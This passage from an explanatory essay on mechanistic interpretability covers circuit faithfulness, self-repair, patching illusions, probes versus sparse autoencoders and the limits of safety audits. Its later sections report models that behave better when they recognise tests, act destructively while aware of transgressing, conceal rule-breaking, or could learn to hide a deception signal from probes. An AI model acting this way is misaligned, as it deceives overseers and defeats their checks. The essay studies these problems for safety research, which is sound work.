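| Negative name movers | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
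| Backup name movers | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of it. But the circuit's heads also depend on the neuron blocks, which the researchers left running. The model couldn't do the task when they removed all the neuron blocks after the first layer.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, with a gap of only 0.1. To show why it was still a worse explanation, the researchers tested for *completeness*, which means that removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model should leave the two with similar performance. The smaller circuit fails when the name movers are removed, because only the full model has backups.

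The 26-head circuit passed tests that removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But a search for the most damaging sets found some that left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the full model, almost as large as the model's original preference for the right name. The circuit is therefore missing something important.

### Later corrections

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative name movers make the model hedge its predictions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of these heads on ordinary web text and found that its name describes only what it does in sentences about people. More generally, when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything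 the head does except this suppression, 76.9% of its effect remained.

The 87% figure also depends on the method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues list six choices in any such test, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate heads or connections. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination. They found that seemingly minor choices can change faithfulness scores a lot, so a score depends on the test as well as the circuit.

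In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on sentences that should make it fail. In one version, they added "Mary was happy" after the first clause, so that both names appear twice and looking for the repeated name no longer helps. In another, "Mary" appears three times.

| Sentences | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
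|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the model it was meant to explain because of the ablation. In the original sentences, only the second "John" had mattered to the heads that detect repetition, so the test replaced their input from every other position with an average. In the new sentences, this hid the repeated "Mary" and left only "John" to suppress, which in effect gave the circuit the answer.

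Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits for these sentences and found all the same heads, with some extra connections. The heads were therefore a better guide to the new sentences than the three-step algorithm (find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other).

As with the digit network, the size of the circuit depends on the tolerance for error. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one on the same task. At 85% faithfulness, the paper's minimum for a circuit, each model's circuit needed 1,000 connections. At 95%, the ordinary model's circuit needed 16,000 and the adversarially trained model's needed 2,000.

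### Other parts can compensate

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested how common such compensation is in ordinary text. They calculated each head's *direct effect*, the amount its output directly adds to the logit of the correct next token. Then they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how far the logit fell. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

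They found compensation for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the original effect, so the model did better without the head.

A model can compensate for a removed component without having a spare copy of it. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation for missing name movers to the negative heads. With no copied name to suppress, these heads stop lowering the right answer's score.

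Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of compensation in general to *layer normalisation*, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything that remains. Suppose a token's logit is 10, of which one head contributes 0.5. If removing the head makes the remaining 9.5 grow by 2%, to 9.69, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other part has taken over the head's function.

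A large gap between a head's direct effect and its ablation effect is therefore a warning that something is compensating.

### A patch can open a dormant pathway

Researchers who think the unit is a direction can patch only the activity along that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this patching can produce the expected answer through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

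Their toy network receives a number x and has three neurons with activity (x, 0, x). The output is

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The third neuron carries the signal. The first has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0. Now take the direction halfway between the first two neurons, v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), and patch along it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

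1. The activity along v is 3.54 in the first run and 0.71 in the second, a difference of 2.83.
2. Adding 2.83 × v, or (2, 2, 0), to the second run's activity of (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch works as well as patching the third neuron, although v doesn't include that neuron. The patch takes the difference between the runs from the first neuron and transfers it to the second, which can change the output.

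Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used a trained search to find directions that carry the order of the names, one in the neuron block of layer 8, which seems to contribute little to the task, and one in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

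| What they patched | Neuron block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activity at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, "later weights" means those that determine where the name movers attend.)

The direction in the residual stream passes both checks, but the one in the neuron block fails both because patching the whole block slightly strengthens the model's preference for the right name. Directions like the second are probably common, since the block's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of their activity have no effect on the output.

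In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion and see it instead as a fact about how the network represents information. They also note that patching the direction in the neuron block changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failed search. Makelov and colleagues argue that several parts share this task, so patching one part is still significant if it removes almost half of the logit difference.

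Wu and colleagues' strongest point is that the first check, which removes the part of a direction that later weights map to zero, can reject a good direction. In the toy network, this removal turns the third neuron's direction into (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. But the vector is now shorter than length 1, and rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, brings the output back to 5. With rescaling, the suspicious direction v also passes, so the check can't separate good from bad directions in this network.

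Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction in the toy network depends on the choice of axes. After a suitable rotation of the three neurons, v plays the role of the third neuron. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the neuron block with the residual stream. Calling the pathway dormant therefore assumes that the two are separate units. The architecture gives good reason to think so, but the patch doesn't show it.

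### Causal abstraction

An interchange intervention requires a precise account of what it means for a network to follow an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops one, partly to stop researchers from telling "just-so" stories about networks. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if some mapping connects its activity to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

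One algorithm for the name task has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the giver's name came first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other name. A researcher can test it as follows:

1. Take the sentence about Mary and John as the base, and "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Anna gave a drink to" as the source.
2. In the algorithm, keep the base's names but take the variable from the source, where the giver's name came first. The algorithm now treats Mary as the giver and answers "John".
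3. In the network, apply the mapping to the activations for both sentences. Replace the base's coordinates for this variable with the source's, reverse the mapping, and run the remaining layers.
4. Count a match if the network also answers "John".

*Interchange accuracy* is the share of matches across many sentence pairs. Researchers usually train the mapping to produce as many matches as possible, then measure the accuracy on new pairs.

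Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the mapping, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. Their theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
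- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition means that the network's input can be determined from its activations. A flexible enough mapping can therefore work like a lookup table. It identifies the inputs, computes the algorithm's answer after the swap, and returns activations that produce this answer.

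Sutter and colleagues found such mappings in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and trained a small reversible neural network as the mapping. For the name task, it reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer mapping was nearly perfect at every stage of the model's training.

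Flexible mappings also removed evidence about where the algorithm's variables are located. In a small network that compares two pairs of inputs, linear mappings worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the variables are easier to find in the earlier layers. This difference disappeared with non-linear mappings.

The obvious remedy is to restrict the mapping, but each restriction assumes an answer to the question of what the unit is:

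| Mapping allowed | Where the variable must be |
|---|---|
| None (use the neurons as they are) | In particular neurons |
| Linear (rotate or reflect the axes) | In a flat subspace |
| Non-linear | Anywhere, including on a curved surface |

High accuracy with a linear mapping is thus evidence about a particular subspace, if one already accepts that the units are subspaces. It can't show that subspaces are better units than curves. The linear mapping's accuracy tracked the largest Pythia model's progress on the name task, while the eight-layer mapping's accuracy did not. Sutter and colleagues say this might lead someone to favour the linear view, but they have no formal justification for it. The linear mapping also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have learned part of the task.

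Testing a mapping on new inputs is more promising. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear mapping on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low, as we would expect if it had memorised its training examples rather than found a general variable. Repeating the search on random networks is another useful control.

### From information to a known role

These problems are easier to avoid if researchers keep four claims apart. Hu and colleagues distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses, and a part that matters from a part whose role is known. The name circuit has an example of each:

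| Claim | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Someone can read it from the activations | The activity of the layer 8 neurons reveals the order of the names |
| The network uses the information | Changing it changes later steps as expected | Patching the order in the residual stream makes the model prefer the wrong name |
| The part matters | Intervening on it changes the output | Patching the negative name movers makes the model prefer the right name more strongly |
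| The part's role is known | It passes tests that rival accounts of its role would fail | One negative head suppresses repeated words in ordinary text, not just names |

Hu and colleagues use birdsong to show why the last two claims differ. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops the bird from singing, but after permanent damage to the same region, the bird recovers its song. The sudden loss disrupts other regions, so its effect on singing reflects more than what the silenced region does.

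Knowing what each part does isn't enough to know how the parts depend on one another. In mice preparing to move, activity in a motor region recovered after experimenters briefly silenced it in one half of the brain, but it didn't recover in time for the movement when they silenced it in both halves. This suggests that each half can restore activity in the other. Removing the name movers and their backups separately and then together would be a similar test.

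Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that ablating a circuit can show that the ablation has an effect for the prompts tested, but not that the behaviour has a unique location.

Hu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis that evidence can overturn. Researchers should first say exactly what they want to explain, then look for evidence at neighbouring levels. If a single neuron seems to explain a behaviour, for instance, they should check whether the rest of the population can support the behaviour without it. Hu and colleagues also cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly stable while the attention heads that carried it out changed. In such cases, a head's role in the algorithm may be a better unit than the head itself.

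### An order of tests

Hu and colleagues want researchers to revisit these questions as results come in rather than answer them only once. A researcher with a candidate component could still begin with four tests, in the following order. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the residual stream illustrates each test.

1. **Compare it with larger and smaller units.** The direction had about as much effect as the whole residual stream, and kept most of its effect without the part that the name movers can't read. The direction in the neuron block fails at this stage.
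2. **Predict specific effects.** The researcher should say in advance what will change, where, and what will stay the same. If the direction tells the name movers where to look, it should resemble the direction that most affects their attention. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads should also write to it, and they do.
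3. **Test new inputs.** Makelov and colleagues used new names, objects and sentence templates, because their search could overfit when it had only a few names to learn from. Sentences that repeat both names are a harder test, since they can also reveal a wrong algorithm.
4. **Try rival explanations.** The S-inhibition heads might tell the name movers to avoid the name "John", or to avoid the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these explanations with sentences in which only one of the two signals was present or the signals conflicted. Both mattered, but position mattered more, so a direction for position alone can't be the whole mechanism.

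## What researchers can do when the assumption fails

A candidate component can fail these tests in different ways, and the best response depends on the failure:

| What goes wrong | What a researcher can do | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Small units change from one training run to the next | Study the larger unit that stays the same, such as a subspace | Claims about the larger unit, but not about its parts |
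| Several explanations pass every test | Report all of them, and look for inputs on which they disagree | Claims on which all of them agree |
| A function has no particular location | Read or change the activity of a whole layer | Claims about what information the layer holds or how it affects the output |
| People can't understand any of the parts | Measure how often the behaviour occurs | Claims about inputs like the ones tested |

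The first response suits GPT-2's unstable latents, which seem to be different axes for the same reproducible subspaces.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) shows why the second is useful. A small transformer had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". Drori looked for circuits by *pruning*, which removes as many parts as possible while keeping the answers right. The two names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could answer equally well by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's.

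Drori repeated the pruning 100 times with different seeds, and 77 of the circuits were accurate enough to keep. Many followed the second rule. That rule always fails when both names have the same gender, but the full model got 81% of those sentences right. A researcher who had pruned only once could easily have reported the wrong rule. By comparing the circuits, a researcher can find the disagreement, then use sentences with two names of the same gender to test which rule is closer to what the model does.

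The last response is to test the model as a black box, as the complex-systems critique might suggest. If a behaviour occurs on a share p of inputs, the chance of missing it in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 10,000 trials without the behaviour, a researcher can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 0.03%. This holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and only if cues that it is being tested don't change the model's behaviour.

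### Probes against SAEs

A linear probe scores each activation vector a as w · a + b, where w and b come from training on labelled examples. The direction w only has to separate the examples, so it can mix many features.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well such probes and SAEs detect harmful requests. They expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because if latents capture the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few of them should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

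They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation. To make the task harder, they added *jailbreaks*, texts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous, such as by asking only how many words the text contained. Another 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

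The researchers measured the *AUROC*, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

- The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and at least 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.
- The best single latent could not even fit the training data.
- About 20 latents together could fit the training data and similar prompts, but did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones.
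- Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap between single latents and the linear probe.

The SAEs also lost relevant information. A linear probe scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts when trained on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations.

These results show that a researcher can detect a property almost perfectly without finding its minimal components. They don't prove that Gemma has no component for harmful intent. Smith and colleagues suggest that the concept may not be a simple combination of a few others, that the SAEs may have missed important directions, or that the SAEs may have represented accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones.

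The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the researchers had used them to clean the data. One of the best latents in an early version seemed to detect question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. If they hadn't corrected this, the linear probe might have learned the same accidental pattern. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods could also reveal such problems.

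Smith and colleagues gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of several disappointing results, including those from other researchers' attempts to use SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but didn't recommend abandoning them.

### Where SAEs still help

SAEs are most useful when researchers don't yet know what to look for. Training a probe requires labelled examples of a concept, whereas an SAE can suggest concepts that nobody had thought to label. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives the examples of finding a model's hidden goal and discovering that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. Once researchers have a specific question, the paper recommends building a dataset for it instead.

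Anthropic also uses SAEs in this exploratory way. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes SAE features and other interpretability methods as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored samples of training transcripts using latents for deception and *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how training scores a task), according to *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of that model's system card.

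Researchers can also describe a whole activation vector without dividing it into units. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a method in which one model translates an activation vector into text and another tries to reconstruct the vector from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to a given statement, and that the first model may invent thoughts. An accurate reconstruction doesn't rule out invented thoughts, since the text could contain false statements alongside the information the second model needs.

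### The pragmatic and ambitious programmes

The disappointing results with SAEs contributed to a wider dispute about what interpretability research should try to achieve. "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability", from Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, recommends that researchers choose a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then measure progress on a *proxy task*, a related problem they can test on current models. It also recommends trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or training a probe. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2025), Nanda said he had become "a big convert to probes".

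The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Although the researchers understood the model only very incompletely, they exposed a problem that the original tests had missed.

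A Google DeepMind team judges interpretability research by whether it improves results on specific tasks, which can include tests of understanding. For example, researchers can give a model a hidden goal and ask colleagues to find it, or predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. The team thinks almost complete reverse engineering is still far out of reach, partly because sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave substantial reconstruction errors and models compensate for removed parts. It considers pursuing that goal one reasonable bet among several, but wants to judge this work by task results too.

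In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the ambitious approach of trying to fully understand how networks work. Gao compares pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. Full understanding is compared to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also thinks a method is more likely to keep working on future models if researchers know why it works.

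Gao proposes two measures of success:

- **Quality of features.** Researchers use their explanations to predict activations, then put the predictions in place of the real ones. The model should perform as well as before.
- **Faithfulness of circuits.** A circuit should be both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour under a strict test such as *causal scrubbing*. This test replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right.

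Gao says that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest versions of these measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones. A medium-term goal is to build a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Gao hopes researchers would learn from studying it how to build an interpretable GPT-2, but accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

In the discussion below the essay, one commenter argued that no person could keep every detail of an advanced model in mind. Answering one question at a time wouldn't solve this, the commenter said, because hidden structure elsewhere in the network could make the answer wrong. Another commenter defended ambitious work, arguing that pragmatic methods may stop working once developers rely on them. For example, if developers train a model until a probe stops detecting deception, the model may learn to hide the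 signal instead of becoming honest. Someone who understood the mechanism would have a better chance of fixing the cause.

Gao's programme requires a set of components that covers the whole network, though the set need not be unique, while Nanda's requires neither coverage nor uniqueness. "The pragmatic interpretability trap" objects that task scores will favour methods that beat simple baselines over methods that produce understanding. This is a real risk for research whose benefits take years to appear, but Google DeepMind's work on SAEs shows the opposite risk, since the team spent much of 2024 improving measures such as reconstruction error without learning whether SAEs were useful.

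By November 2026, the field had not settled on either approach. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists both among six research orientations, which also include studying how mechanisms develop during training.

### Training networks to have units

Developers can also try to make the assumption true by training networks with simpler parts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, describes language models in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer weights. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

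When each neuron in a model has few connections, spreading a concept over many neurons is harder. The researchers trained such models on Python code, then pruned them to isolate the circuit for each of 20 simple tasks. At the same accuracy, these circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar overall performance.

A successful prediction about new inputs is much better evidence for an explanation of a circuit than the circuit's size. For example, one circuit determines whether a model closes a nested list with two brackets or a flat list with one. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so this explanation predicts that the model will close a long nested list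 with one bracket, as if it were flat. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

The main drawback is that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a fixed number of non-zero weights, a wider model was more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect to train frontier models this way. Instead, they tried connecting a sparse model to an ordinary one with *bridges*, which translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a string with the other type of mark, though a second edit had a weaker effect.

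Later work gives reasons to be cautious about these circuits. Drori confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but also found that pruning can produce a circuit for a task the model never learned. In a nonsense task, the model had to predict "when" after a sentence about a woman and "is" after one about a man, and a circuit of about 30 parts was over 95% accurate. Some parts also had different functions in the pruned circuit than in the full model. These are faults of the pruning method, so sparse training may still produce simple mechanisms. Drori also set the activity of removed parts to zero, whereas OpenAI's researchers set it to an average, which may give more faithful circuits.

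In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time, without choosing a task in advance, and had a language model describe the texts on which the removal mattered. They tested each description by restoring the weight only where the description applied, which had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and then only where it didn't apply, which had to recover at most 25%. The descriptions also had to work on new text.

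About 15% of the non-zero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model had a short description that worked across the training data, as did 9.6% in a second sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training therefore helps considerably, but most of the non-zero weights still lack such a description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

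Another approach limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can affect the output at each token. In an automated test of neuron descriptions where guessing scores 0.5, its neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same loss. The sparse model needed neuron blocks eight times as wide to match that loss.

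This model also lets researchers test tools for finding units against known answers, which is rarely possible. Each neuron block is built to output a sum of eight known vectors, so an SAE should be able to find them. Korznikov and colleagues gave an SAE the correct number of latents and the correct number active at a time, but the average cosine similarity between each true vector and the closest SAE direction was only 0.465. A transcoder, which works from the block's input, reached 0.709. SAEs can therefore miss real units in a language model as well as in artificial data.

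### What this means for safety claims

Finding a component linked to deception can support a warning even if researchers understand little else about the model. They still need to check what the component does, because it may also be active when the model reads a story about a liar. Failing to find such a component is much weaker evidence that the model is not deceptive.

Suppose auditors initially think there is a 10% chance that a model contains a mechanism for deceiving its users. Assume their search never raises a false alarm. If they find nothing, the remaining probability depends on how likely the search was to find a mechanism that exists:

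| Chance of finding an existing mechanism | Probability that one exists after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 3% | 9.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 0% |

Auditors can show that a model has no mechanism for deception only if their search never misses one. Even a complete list of components may not be enough, because the auditors could mislabel the important component, or the deception could come from several components that each look harmless.

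Anthropic's 2026 system cards contain both kinds of claim. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes acts recklessly or destructively in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive". For the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 4a* of the online summary, interpretability methods regularly revealed internal signs of concealment while the model was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning gave no hint of it. These are positive findings, so they don't depend on a complete list of components.

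The claims that something is absent are more limited. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) says that the company's monitoring "did not find any instances" of long-term strategic deception. Here Anthropic reports the result of a search without claiming that the model is incapable of deception. The card also raises the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Its analysis of the model's internals appears in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is.

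A search that finds no problems would be more informative if laboratories estimated how often their searches miss real ones. They could deliberately train hidden goals into models and report how many their auditors find. If the auditors found 18 of 20, that would suggest a detection rate of about 90% for deliberately trained goals, though the rate could be much lower for goals that arise in ordinary training.
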